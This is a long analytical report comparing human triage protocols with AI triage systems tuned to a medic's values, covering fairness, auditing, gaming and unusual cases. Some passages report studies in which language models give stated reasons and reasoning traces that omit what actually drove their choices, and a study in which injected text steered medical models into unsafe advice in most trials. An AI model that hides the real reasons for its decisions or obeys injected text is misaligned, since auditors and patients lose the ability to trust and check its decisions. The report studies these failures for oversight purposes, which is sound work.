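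Under Article 7 of the Geneva Convention, wounded soldiers cannot give up their rights, even voluntarily. If A could not validly agree to wait because of the attack, Moreno probably could not agree to it on A's behalf either.

Letting each medic choose also leads to unequal treatment. Suppose two attackers with identical wounds arrive at two field hospitals, each alongside a soldier with an equal medical claim. One hospital uses Moreno's system, which has a merit target of 0.3, and the other uses Lee's, which has a target of 0.9. If we use the ratings from the earlier example and consider only merit focus, Moreno's system ranks the attacker first and Lee's ranks the soldier first, so one attacker waits because of which hospital the ambulance went to.

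The obvious reply is that human medics already differ and a casualty has never been able to choose between Moreno and Lee, so anyone who objects to the system should object to the medics too.

That is partly right, so tuning can't be faulted for introducing inequality into a fair process. But medical services generally treat variation between medics as a fault and use training and protocols to reduce it. Tuning a separate system to each medic would deliberately preserve it. A medic facing A might also hesitate or ask a colleague, while a system with a fixed target would apply the same view of blame to every attacker.

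Protocols also impose values, as SALT does with its expectant category. But SALT's questions are the same for A and D whichever medic arrives, although medics may answer them differently.

DARPA's other proposed use would avoid the inequality between hospitals by making a carefully chosen group of experts the standard for the entire force, so Moreno's and Lee's units would use the same target. The group would resemble a protocol committee, but with less deliberation. For its own evaluations, DARPA expected a pool of perhaps three to five people, who would answer independently and would not need to agree. The resulting distribution of private answers can include a preference that nobody has had to defend to others, unlike the SALT committee's consensus.

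A common standard also has a drawback. Sorensen and colleagues cite research that found more unfairness when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. If every hospital used Lee's merit target, attackers would lose priority everywhere instead of only at Lee's. This risk calls for care in choosing what goes into a common standard, but it hardly justifies letting each medic decide how much blame matters.

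### The version of the argument that survives

Expert disagreement can justify copying one person's values, but only for some decisions. Experts who accept the same medical facts still disagree about some decisions, and in some of those, more than one answer is medically sound, lawful and ethical. Within that range of acceptable answers, it is reasonable to prefer a system that matches the considered view of the person accountable for it, if developers have checked that the view is stable. The medical service, not the individual medic, should set the range.

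This version of the argument does not support tuning a system's focus on casualties' merit or affiliation in military triage. It might justify tuning when the system searches for more casualties or stays with current ones, how much weight it gives to personal safety, within limits, and the threshold at which a casualty gets a red tag.

Suppose Moreno would accept four unnecessary red tags to find one more severely injured casualty, and Lee would accept only one. Moreno's system should then tag a casualty red when the chance of severe injury is above 20%, and Lee's when it is above 50%. A casualty with a 30% chance would be tagged red at Moreno's hospital and yellow at Lee's.

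That is still unequal treatment, and a service might reasonably set one threshold for both hospitals or vary it only with the number of ambulances. But the difference doesn't depend on who the casualty is or what the casualty did, and neither Article 12 nor the WMA's rules settle which threshold is right. That makes the threshold a better candidate for alignment than blame or loyalty.

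## What can be audited in each approach

A medical service that rules out blame and loyalty as grounds for priority needs a way to check that its medics and its software comply. People call a system "auditable" when they can do any of three different things:

- Rule review: someone reads the rule before use and looks for steps that are unlawful, unfair or medically wrong.
- Reconstruction: someone goes back to a single decision and works out why this casualty got this tag or this ambulance place.
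- Pattern testing: someone examines many decisions, real or simulated, to see whether one group of people does worse than another.

A rule can pass a review of its wording and still fail a test of its results. For example, a score that never mentions race can still rank Black patients too low, and auditors would find this only by checking its rankings for patterns.

### Auditing START and SALT

Protocols do best on rule review. A reader can see that none of START's five questions concerns blame, rank or nationality, so those facts cannot change a tag if the responder follows the rule. A reader can also see the problem with casualty C, whose assessment ends at "can walk" before anyone considers the bleeding arm.

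To reconstruct a triage decision, an auditor needs a record of the observations behind it. If patient A's card records 34 breaths a minute, the auditor can run START again and get red, but the auditor can't tell from the colour alone whether the medic counted 34 breaths, failed to find a pulse or guessed. Kahn and colleagues could identify seven mistagged passengers after the California train crash only because they had evidence that those passengers had walked.

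SALT's grey tag is harder to reconstruct because it also depends on the medic's forecast of survival. B's card may list every sign, but SALT provides no calculation for the forecast, so an auditor can only ask another clinician whether it was reasonable. Recording how many ambulances the medic expected would help, because a grey tag that made sense with one ambulance could look indefensible to an auditor who knows that six arrived ten minutes later.

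*Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* describes how New York's guidelines for rationing ventilators handle disputed judgments in two stages. During the emergency, patients can appeal only on technical grounds, such as staff deciding to withdraw a ventilator without considering all the clinical criteria. Reviewers then periodically check every case to confirm that staff followed the guidelines. One medic with five casualties could hardly hear appeals, but a later review would be feasible if someone had kept notes.

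Pattern testing is easy with a published rule because outsiders can apply the rule to old patient records without anyone's permission. Researchers did this on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What outsiders found in published ventilator rules

In 2020, US states prepared for a shortage of ventilators and intensive-care beds by issuing or revising crisis standards of care, which are rules for deciding who gets treatment when there isn't enough for everyone. Many used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the scores. Patients with low totals got priority because they seemed most likely to survive. Like START, these hospital rules turn a few measurements into a priority group.

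Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, applied three widely copied versions of the score to 111,885 intensive-care admissions at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. If the score worked equally well for everyone, Black and White patients in the same priority group should have died at similar rates. In the top priority group of the Pennsylvania version, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients, which means the score made Black patients look sicker than they were.

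To estimate the harm, Miller and colleagues raised the cutoff for Black patients by two points, the change needed to make the death rates match after adjusting for differences between hospitals. They counted the patients whose priority rose as having been wrongly deprioritized.

| Version | Score needed for top priority | Black patients wrongly left out in a severe shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Below 6 | 2,601 of 16,688 (15.6%) |
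| New York | Below 8 | 1,501 (9.0%) |
| Maryland | Below 9 | 1,086 (6.5%) |

Because the score is a simple sum, the researchers could also look for the source of the error. At the same kidney rating, Black patients had about 9% lower odds of death than White patients. That rating relies on blood creatinine, which is on average higher in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function. At the same blood-clotting rating, Black patients had higher odds of death than White patients, so correcting the kidney rating alone might not be enough.

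These patients were all treated before COVID-19, and no hospital refused them a bed. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, a later study of 2,554 COVID-19 patients in the Yale system, found a similar mismatch. Black patients had higher SOFA scores but not significantly higher mortality.

Massachusetts published its triage rule on 7 April 2020, and advocates objected that it gave lower priority to people with chronic illnesses, who are more often disabled or from minority groups. Within two weeks the state replaced the points for chronic illness with a doctor's estimate of whether the patient would live another one or five years. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) covers 498 patients whom six Boston-area hospitals scored in case ventilators ran out. The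 rule put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of all other patients.

That difference is based on only 12 Black patients and is barely statistically significant. Its cause also differs from the one in Miller's data. The Massachusetts score predicted death about equally well for Black and White patients, and more Black patients scored badly because more of them were severely ill. Correcting the arithmetic would not remove the disparity, so the state would have to decide whether to accept it.

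An open rule lets people compare it with alternatives. Riviello and colleagues simulated a lottery for ventilators. In a mild shortage, the lottery led to 23 extra deaths among 244 patients, compared with 8 under the triage score, and it didn't consistently help any racial group.

The Massachusetts revision made the rule harder to audit. Reviewers can check a list of illnesses against a patient's records, but a doctor's estimate of five-year survival is a personal judgment, like the decision to assign SALT's grey tag. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* warns that vague instructions about prognosis invite prejudice against disabled and older people, whom the revision was partly meant to protect.

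Disability groups have changed a triage policy by reviewing its written rules alone. Alabama's 2010 criteria allegedly allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities or dementia. Two advocacy groups complained to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state agreed to take down the criteria and not to use similar provisions again. The state had already issued new guidelines in February, but the old document was still on some state websites, and it was unclear whether it still applied.

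Utah made more detailed changes that August, listed in HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). The state removed long-term life expectancy as a factor, ended blanket exclusions for age or disability, and stopped penalizing patients who would need a ventilator for longer. It also told hospitals to adjust the survival score where a disability would distort it. Both cases show that critics can get a published rule changed before hospitals use it to deny anyone a ventilator, although HHS closed them without finding either state liable, so they don't establish that the old rules were illegal.

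Critics can audit a triage rule only if they can see it. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found public guidelines for only 26 states, and hospitals may not have followed them.

### What a learned system can record

Kitware's regression method, in which a language model rates the options and a formula picks the one closest to the target, can produce a fairly full log for each decision:

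- the attribute definitions and the worked examples given to the model
- the alignment target
- the model's rating of each option on each attribute
- the distance between those ratings and the target
- the model's written reason for each rating

A rule review can cover the definitions, the target and the formula. Kitware has published its software as open source, so outsiders can read it too. A military lawyer who saw "merit focus" on the list of attributes could object before anyone used the system. This is an advantage over a human medic, whose views on attackers are not written down for review.

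An auditor can also redo the formula's arithmetic, but can't tell from the log why the model rated "D first" at 0.9 for merit focus rather than 0.6. That rating is the formula's most important input. It comes from billions of numbers inside the language model that nobody can read as a set of rules, and a rerun may produce a different rating.

Systems steered only by a prompt leave less to check because they produce no ratings or distances. In the 2024 system by Hu and colleagues, the model answered several times, and the software randomly picked one of the explanations that supported the winning answer. The medic could therefore have seen a different explanation for the same decision. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that explanations from language models have "clear caveats".

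### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer, and plausible if it only sounds right. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something in the question. If the change alters the answer but the explanation doesn't mention what was changed, the explanation has left out a real cause.

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) directly tested whether the reasons language models gave for choosing between doctors matched what influenced their choices. The researchers varied the doctors' profiles to measure how much each detail affected the choice, then compared those effects with 21,143 stated reasons.

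| Detail | Share of measured influence | Share of reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's gender | 3.0% | 0.03% at most |
| Doctor's ethnicity | 3.5% | 0.03% at most |
| Position in the list | 8.2% | 4% at most |

The effects were modest but not trivial for the doctors. Models chose Hispanic women 5.65 percentage points more often than White men with otherwise comparable profiles. An auditor who relied on the stated reasons would have found at most about six mentions of gender among the 21,143 and concluded that gender played no part.

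Many current models write a long reasoning trace before the answer the user sees, and the trace seems to be more informative. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) planted misleading claims in 1,153 medical questions and found that the traces mentioned the claims far more often than the visible answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword count and found that 87.5% of traces acknowledged a planted hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. These figures are rough, because a keyword can appear without the model relying on the hint. An auditor should still ask for the trace as well as the reason shown to the medic.

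Traces leave things out too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, disclosed some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

The steps a trace does contain may not have much effect on the answer either. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models 100 medical exam questions, then blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked again. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), removing a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and the change was about as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The test probably understates how much the reasoning matters, because a model can recover the missing information from another step. Even so, the result gives little support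 for treating each step as a cause of the decision.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning traces can be faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than other models, although the study tested only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to do the task. This is reassuring for a long dosage calculation but less so for an attribute rating, because a model can probably judge how strongly "D first" reflects blame without writing anything down.

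Human medics can also give reasons that aren't the real ones. A medic who sent D because of loyalty might sincerely say that D looked worse. So an unfaithful explanation doesn't make a learned system worse than a medic, but it does mean an auditor shouldn't count the written reason as evidence of compliance.

An auditor also cannot infer from good performance that a model's explanations are faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, concludes that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are all misleading signs of faithfulness. Its own test deletes part of the case and checks whether the answer changes, without considering what the model writes about itself.

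### Changing one detail at a time

Auditors can also test for patterns by running a case, changing one detail that shouldn't matter, and running it again. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of counterfactual test to emergency triage in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, a paper in *npj Digital Medicine*.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of three open-source language models on emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. Each comparison paired two patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and the models had to choose who should go first. It reports that with neutral clinical information, all three models chose the patient who got worse at a rate well above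 chance.

The researchers then added a detail to that patient's record, such as a psychiatric history or frequent emergency visits. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, gives the main results:

- Describing the patient as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and did some harm in every model and at both hospitals.
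- A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%.
- Stigmatizing wording did more harm than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.
- Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

Checking the choices against real patients' outcomes is a considerable strength, since switching away from the patient who deteriorated is plainly a mistake in that case. The wording result is harder to interpret. One pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These phrases carry different stigma but also describe different medical situations, so a doctor might reasonably respond to them differently.

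The finding on race may not hold for other designs. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) changed a single word for race or sex in otherwise identical emergency cases and gave them to teams of models that decide jointly. It found unequal allocation of care and calls for audits of the whole system. Jarrett also stresses that bias varies by model, so a hospital would have to repeat the test on the model it bought, and presumably again after each update.

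A service could use the same method to check whether blame or loyalty affects the system's choices. A tester could write 1,000 pairs of casualties with similar injuries, label one in each pair "suspected attacker" and the other "soldier", then swap the labels. If the system goes by injuries alone, the swap should make no difference. If the place in the ambulance goes to whoever is labelled "soldier" both before and after the swap in 240 pairs, the labels are deciding about a quarter of the choices, regardless of the reasons the system writes. The tester should also run some pairs twice without changing anything, to see how many choices change by chance.

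Counterfactual testing would not work on a human medic, who would notice the swapped label and need weeks to get through the cases. It would be pointless with START, which has no input for the label. But the test can only detect biases triggered by details the tester thinks to vary. Jarrett and colleagues varied 18 kinds of detail and would have missed a bias triggered by any other kind.

### The records for choosing D over A

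Suppose D gets the last ambulance place and A's family later asks why. The decision came either from a medic who had used START or SALT, or from a system tuned to Moreno's targets for merit focus (0.3) and affiliation focus (0.9).

| Auditor's question | Medic with a protocol | System tuned to Moreno |
|---|---|---|
| Why were A and D both in the running? | Both had red tags, which an auditor can check if the card lists the signs | The log contains the descriptions the system received |
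| Why did D go first? | The protocol gives no reason, so the auditor has to ask the medic | D's distance from the targets was 0.61 and A's was 0.71 |
| Did loyalty decide it? | Only the medic knows | Yes. Without affiliation focus, the distances are 0.60 for D and 0.10 for A |
| Why did "D first" get 0.8 for affiliation focus? | Does not arise | The model wrote a reason, which may not be the real one |

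For this decision, the learned system leaves the better record. The protocol can be audited only up to the red tags, and the choice between A and D comes after that, so a medic who chose D out of loyalty to the unit would leave no record of that motive. The learned system's log shows that D went first because of Moreno's loyalty to the unit, which in a war between states would be evidence of a breach of the Geneva Convention.

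Much of this advantage comes simply from requiring a record. A service could require medics to write down how they broke a tie, or to toss the coin in front of a witness. Neither requirement would reveal a medic who lied, but a recorded coin toss would be simple to check.

Neither approach gives an auditor much evidence for checking the choice between red and grey. A language model's survival forecast would be no easier to check than a medic's. An auditor could still compare many such forecasts with who survived, as Miller and colleagues did with SOFA, but that would be little help in judging whether the forecast for B was sound.

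### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must document how they work, build in automatic logging, and design them so that people can oversee them in use. People seriously affected by a decision based on such a system also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For the decision about the ambulance place, giving the targets and distances might meet this requirement, even though nobody could explain the ratings.

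These high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list.

The Act's requirements probably wouldn't apply to a program that simply follows START, because the Act's introductory text says its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The exclusion makes some sense for reviewing the rules, since anyone can read START, but it also means the Act wouldn't require such a program to log the breathing rates and pulses that an auditor needs to reconstruct a tag.

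The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A's family would therefore have no right under the Act to learn why D went first at the military base, even if the base were in the EU. If an army lent its triage system to a civilian ambulance service after a train crash, the Act would cover that use.

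## How each approach can be gamed

Gaming a system means changing the information it receives, or the results its evaluators measure, to get a different output or a better score without changing the underlying facts. A casualty who can walk games START by staying on the ground to avoid a green tag, and a medic games it by counting 29 breaths a minute and writing down 31 to get someone a red tag.

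Relatives who invent a symptom are gaming triage because they change the medical information. Pleading doesn't change it, and relatives can sway a decision without gaming it. One paramedic in *Negotiating grey areas*, an interview study of cardiac arrests, described continuing resuscitation a little longer so that the family could be in the room. Medics can also depart from a protocol without gaming it. A miscount is an honest error, and openly giving a red tag to a walking casualty with an open chest wound is a justified exception to START's first rule because the reason is medical. Relying on instinct isn't gaming either. *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders* (Klein, Burkle and colleagues, 2016) found that 8% of 403 medical providers sorted casualties by gut feeling instead of a structured method.

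| Who | With a protocol | With a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties and relatives | Exaggerate symptoms or refuse to walk | Claim to be a victim, or to belong to the medic's unit |
| Responders | Record a breathing rate just over the cutoff | Answer probes untruthfully |
| Institutions | Give treatments that raise priority | Alter the alignment target |
| Developers | Pick a reference standard that flatters the protocol | Raise the alignment score without improving triage |

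### Published thresholds

There is very little direct evidence of gaming in mass-casualty incidents. Researchers can identify wrong triage tags by comparing them with hospital records, but they usually can't tell whether someone chose the wrong tag deliberately.

Everyday emergency care provides some evidence. Pather, Mash and van Hoving interviewed 20 senior clinicians in South Africa for *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* (2025). The triage score used there includes whether a patient can move around. A clinician at one health centre described patients who arrived slumped and silent in a wheelchair, then got up and took an ordinary seat once a nurse had triaged them. They had a strong incentive, since patients triaged green (non-urgent) at one hospital often waited 16 hours or more.

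These are clinicians' impressions, and nobody counted the cases. A patient who exaggerates may still be right that their triage category is wrong. One young patient with a green tag for abdominal cramps gave up waiting, saw a private doctor and was dead on arrival at the hospital later that day.

A dishonest responder can see from START's cutoffs exactly what to write to put a patient in a chosen category. SALT is no safer. It has no numerical cutoffs, so a medic who wants to favour someone can report "respiratory distress", and an auditor has no count to check it against.

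### Heart transplants after the 2018 rule change

The best-documented medical parallel is the US waiting list for donor hearts. In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the list, replaced its three priority levels with six. A patient's level depends largely on which treatment they receive, on the assumption that sicker patients get more intensive treatment.

Khazanie and Drazner (2019), in *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy*, describe a patient with low blood pressure and a failing heart. One doctor might insert a balloon pump, a device in the aorta that helps the heart push blood, and the patient would get status 2. Another might start inotropes, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, and the same patient would get status 3.

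Before the change, commenters warned that hospitals would use the pump to move patients up the list, according to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack and Messick, 2023). The committee in charge tightened the criteria but kept the pump in status 2 because patients with pumps were then dying at rates similar to those of other status 2 patients.

Use of both pumps and exceptions rose after the change. An exception lets a hospital request a higher status for a patient who doesn't meet the standard criteria. The table combines figures cited in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) and *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) with results from *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support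 for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020), where the temporary devices include balloon pumps.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant patients supported with a balloon pump | 7.0% | 24.9% |
| Heart-failure shock patients given a temporary device, US transplant centres | 25.4% | 42.6% |
| The same, at other US and Canadian centres | 24.5% | 24.1% |
| Exception requests on the waiting list | 3.4% | 17.8% |
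| Recipients who had an exception at transplant | 10% | 32% |

The comparison between centres is the most informative. Device use rose only where a device could move someone up the list. If patients had become sicker or devices had improved, use should have risen elsewhere too. However, the study covered only 14 centres and 384 admissions.

Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, forecast listings under the new levels by sorting patients listed before the change according to their treatment at the time. The share of new patients listed at status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than forecast.

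After the change, death rates among patients with pumps moved closer to those of status 3 patients, as one would expect if doctors had begun using pumps in less urgent cases. Anagnostides and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Gaming or good medicine

Khazanie and Drazner think the word "gaming" grossly oversimplifies what these doctors do. A doctor's first duty is to the patient they are treating, and a pump may bring that patient a heart in time at an acceptable risk. A doctor who reads the rules strictly also puts their own patient behind the patients of doctors who don't.

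That last argument explains why gaming spreads, but the practice still harms other patients. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, a 2018 ethics paper, points out that shortening one patient's wait lengthens someone else's. It defines manipulation as treatment given solely to raise priority. That definition excludes a pump with any real medical purpose, and hospital data rarely reveal a doctor's motive. The paper found no study of how common manipulation was.

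The new rule may have worked well overall even if some doctors gamed it. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, a 2026 study of high-urgency patients, found that fewer patients died or deteriorated on the waitlist after the change, and that post-transplant survival at three years was similar. The study excluded patients on heart-lung machines.

Many of the exceptions also look justified. Coemans and colleagues compared each group's risk of death with that of patients at status 6, the lowest active level. The risk was 10.2 times as high for patients who met the standard criteria for status 2, 7.8 times as high for those with a status 2 exception, and 2.6 times as high for those who met the criteria for status 3. Patients with exceptions were therefore much closer in risk to status 2 than to status 3, so the standard criteria had probably left out some very sick people.

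The review of exceptions was weak, though. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, found that regional boards approved 96.9% of requests. Patients moved up the waiting list as soon as their hospital applied, and a quarter of the 8,269 patients had a new heart before the board received the paperwork. Boards later denied the requests of 115 of them, who by then had gone ahead of 7,381 other candidates. Late review of triage exceptions would have the same problem, because a place in an ambulance can't be reassigned after it has been used.

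In December 2023 the network's board approved a stricter rule in OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023). Except in emergencies, hospitals would have to show that inotropes had failed before a patient with a pump could qualify for status 2. According to Carmack and Messick, between 65% and 83% of earlier pump patients would not have met this requirement. That doesn't show that their doctors were gaming the earlier rule, since nobody had required them to try the drugs first. The committee applied the same requirement to similar devices because it expected hospitals to switch to them otherwise.

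START is less open to this kind of gaming because it sorts casualties mostly by signs rather than treatments. England's Ten Second Triage is more open to it, because a friend could get a walking casualty a red label by putting on an unnecessary tourniquet.

### False inputs to a learned system

A system tuned to Moreno depends on Moreno's answers to the probes, and it is often easy to guess what a probe measures. Volunteers in a study have little reason to lie, but a medic whose answers will set real priorities might lie to look impartial or to make the system favour their own unit.

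A single false answer could change who gets the ambulance place. In the earlier example, with a merit target of 0.3, the system gives D the place if Moreno's affiliation target is above about 0.79. If six honest answers averaged 0.75, A would get the place. Raising one answer from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift the average to 0.80, and D would get it instead.

Someone with access to the software could skip the probes and edit Moreno's merit target directly. A programmer could also tamper with START by raising its breathing cutoff from 30 to 40 breaths per minute, but any trained medic could expose that with a test case. The merit target has no published value to check against, so the service would need to keep a protected copy and rerun old cases to see whether the answers had changed.

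Casualties and bystanders can also give false information. A might claim to be a passer-by, or A's friend might say that D started the fight, and a medic has no time to investigate. A system that rewards merit gives people a reason to make such claims, even if they don't know the target. *Directed altruistic living donation* describes similar appeals in patients' adverts for living organ donors, which list charity work, mention church activities and stress that the illness is not the patient's fault.

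Even a documented claim can be insincere. Israel gives registered organ donors priority if they later need a transplant. *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* explains that people could gain this priority by registering and ticking a box that asks for a cleric to be consulted, expecting the cleric to refuse. There is no evidence that anyone in Israel has done this.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction instead of information. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, published in October 2026, lists it among the threats to hospitals that use these models. In triage, the injected text could be in a casualty's notes or a record forwarded from elsewhere.

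*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, from December 2025, tested three commercial models in simulated conversations with patients. Injected text produced unsafe treatment advice in 102 of 108 trials (94%). Two models failed every time, and the third failed in 30 of 36 trials. The study didn't test triage, and newer models may resist injection better.

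Kitware's method, which has the model rate each option before a formula chooses, would only partly limit the damage, because injected text could still change the ratings, though not the formula. If the text lowered the affiliation rating for "D first" from 0.8 to 0.5, A would get the place. Developers could block most such text by giving the model only numbers and fixed categories, but the model would lose the descriptions it uses to judge merit.

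### Why a pulse is harder to fake than a story

A second medic or a monitor can check casualty A's pulse, but neither can confirm A's account of the attack. Casualties can still partly control some of the signs START uses. A could breathe fast on purpose or ignore commands, but would have to keep doing so through every reassessment. Hiding a wrist pulse would be much harder.

Self-reports can mislead even when patients are honest. *Over-triage occurs when considering the patient's pain*, a study of Korean emergency patients, found that patients whose triage category took pain into account were less severely ill than others in the same category. One explanation it suggests is that anxiety can make pain worse.

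Anagnostides and colleagues therefore recommend basing urgency more on features that people can't easily manipulate. They also favour a continuous score over a few broad levels, because a tiny change can make a large difference at a sharp cutoff. Under START, one extra breath a minute can move a patient from yellow to red. With a continuous score, a small lie would gain less, but a big lie would still raise a patient's priority.

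The person who records a measurement can also falsify it. In Germany, doctors exaggerated how ill their liver patients were, and courts convicted several people. OPTN reports that donation rates there fell by 20% to 40% after the scandal. A monitor that sent its readings straight to the triage program would at least stop a medic from writing 31 when the reading is 29.

### Better scores without better triage

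Developers can game a system without falsifying information about casualties. Cohn and colleagues measure trustworthiness by the alignment score. That is convenient for research, but once funding or a contract depends on the score, developers have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest. They could test on scenarios the system handles well, or try several scoring methods and report the one that gives the highest score. They could also have the system copy a clinician's faults. Cohn and colleagues warn that a system tuned to a strong focus on quality of life could give severely disabled patients lower priority. Such a system would score higher as it treated those patients worse.

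The same copying could also raise trust ratings. None of this shows that the program's teams have gamed their results. Protocol developers face a similar temptation when they choose a reference standard.

Organ allocation shows how a well-meant score can backfire. From 2021, US regulators monitored more closely how many donated organs each regional procurement organization wasted. These organizations may bypass the waiting list when an organ is at risk of spoiling, and Anagnostides and colleagues blame the monitoring for a rise in this practice. Bypasses rose from 2% of kidney allocations in 2020 to 18% in 2023. The number of discarded organs also rose.

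Evaluators could make gaming harder by hiding some probes from developers and also scoring systems on medical results, such as how many casualties who needed urgent surgery got a red tag. A developer could still neglect whatever the evaluators left out.

### Whether secrecy would help

People can use published thresholds to work out what to report, but keeping START's thresholds secret would be impractical because thousands of responders have to learn them. Responders are also the people best placed to misreport a breathing rate, so secrecy would mainly affect casualties, who probably don't know the cutoff anyway.

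A learned system's targets would be easier to hide than a protocol's rules, but even without knowing Moreno's merit target, A can guess that "I was only passing by" sounds better than "I attacked them".

Organ allocation has been abused under both published rules and opaque discretion. Hospitals exploited the published rules about pumps. Procurement organizations each made their own opaque decisions about when to bypass the list, and critics found that these bypasses tended to favour wealthier patients. After federal scrutiny began in 2025, bypasses fell from 20% of allocations in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. A secret formula might be harder to abuse than opaque discretion, but the fall suggests that oversight was more useful than obscurity.

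Secrecy would also make errors harder for outsiders to find and correct. Outsiders found the racial error in the ventilator scores, and got Alabama's and Utah's rules changed, because they could read them. Openness may also reduce some gaming. One South African hospital explained its triage system to the community, and a clinician there told Pather and colleagues that this had helped quite a lot because most people now understood it.

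It makes more sense to publish the rule and keep secret which decisions an auditor will check. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits with penalties for treatment that doctors can't justify, and cite theoretical work in which a few checks are enough to discourage false reports. If auditors check one case in ten and always detect a false report, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the person gains by lying. That might deter a hospital that wants more transplants, but would be less likely to deter a medic who thinks a false breathing rate will save a friend's life.

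## What happens in cases nobody planned for

A triage system can fail even when everyone reports the facts honestly, if the case is unlike the ones its designers had in mind. The injuries, the state of resources, or the moral choice may be unfamiliar, and each strains a different part of the system.

| What is unfamiliar | Example | Weak point of a protocol | Weak point of a learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
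| Injury or hazard | A nerve agent has stopped a casualty's breathing | The usual signs no longer mean what they mean after ordinary injuries | The language model's medical knowledge, or the library of past cases, may not cover the hazard |
| Resources | More than 200 gunshot patients arrive at one hospital | The red category may hold far more people than staff can treat | The system may choose only among options that someone listed in advance |
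| Moral conflict | Some patients have do-not-resuscitate orders | No rule covers them | Nobody has measured what the user thinks about them |

### Hazards that change what the signs mean

START relies on two generalizations about injured people: someone who can walk is in no immediate danger, and someone who doesn't breathe after a responder opens the airway is beyond help. A nerve agent such as sarin can make both false. Sarin blocks the enzyme that switches off signals from nerves to muscles and glands. Fluid fills the airways, and the breathing muscles twitch and then stop working. An antidote and a ventilator can save some people at that stage, but START tags them black. A casualty who walks up with a tight chest and pinpoint pupils gets a green tag, even if the poisoning is getting worse.

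SALT works better because the responder can inject an antidote before checking whether the casualty is breathing. In the modified SALT that Mehralian and colleagues tested, a poisoned casualty who is gasping or has no pulse is tagged grey only after receiving any available antidote. This still depends on someone recognizing the poison and having the antidote.

Contamination also limits what responders can do, since they may have no equipment for giving breaths in the contaminated area, or "hot zone". Mehralian and colleagues describe a 2005 change to JumpSTART, the children's version of START, for use there. A child who doesn't start breathing in the hot zone gets only a provisional black tag. The tag becomes final if the child still doesn't breathe after two rescue breaths outside the zone.

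Few studies have directly measured START's accuracy in chemical incidents, and a trial with sarin would be unethical. *Optimizing Medical Care during a Nerve Agent Mass Casualty Incident* (De Rouck, Benhassine and colleagues, 2024) simulated an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway in 1995, combining models of how the gas spreads, how people escape and how victims deteriorate. A follow-up, *Impact of antidote quantity, timing and prehospital strategies* (De Rouck, Benhassine and colleagues, 2025), varied the antidote supply, the arrival time of medical teams and the evacuation policy to see how each affected survival. Such models can help a city decide how much antidote to stock, but they don't test whether START puts real poisoned people in the right category.

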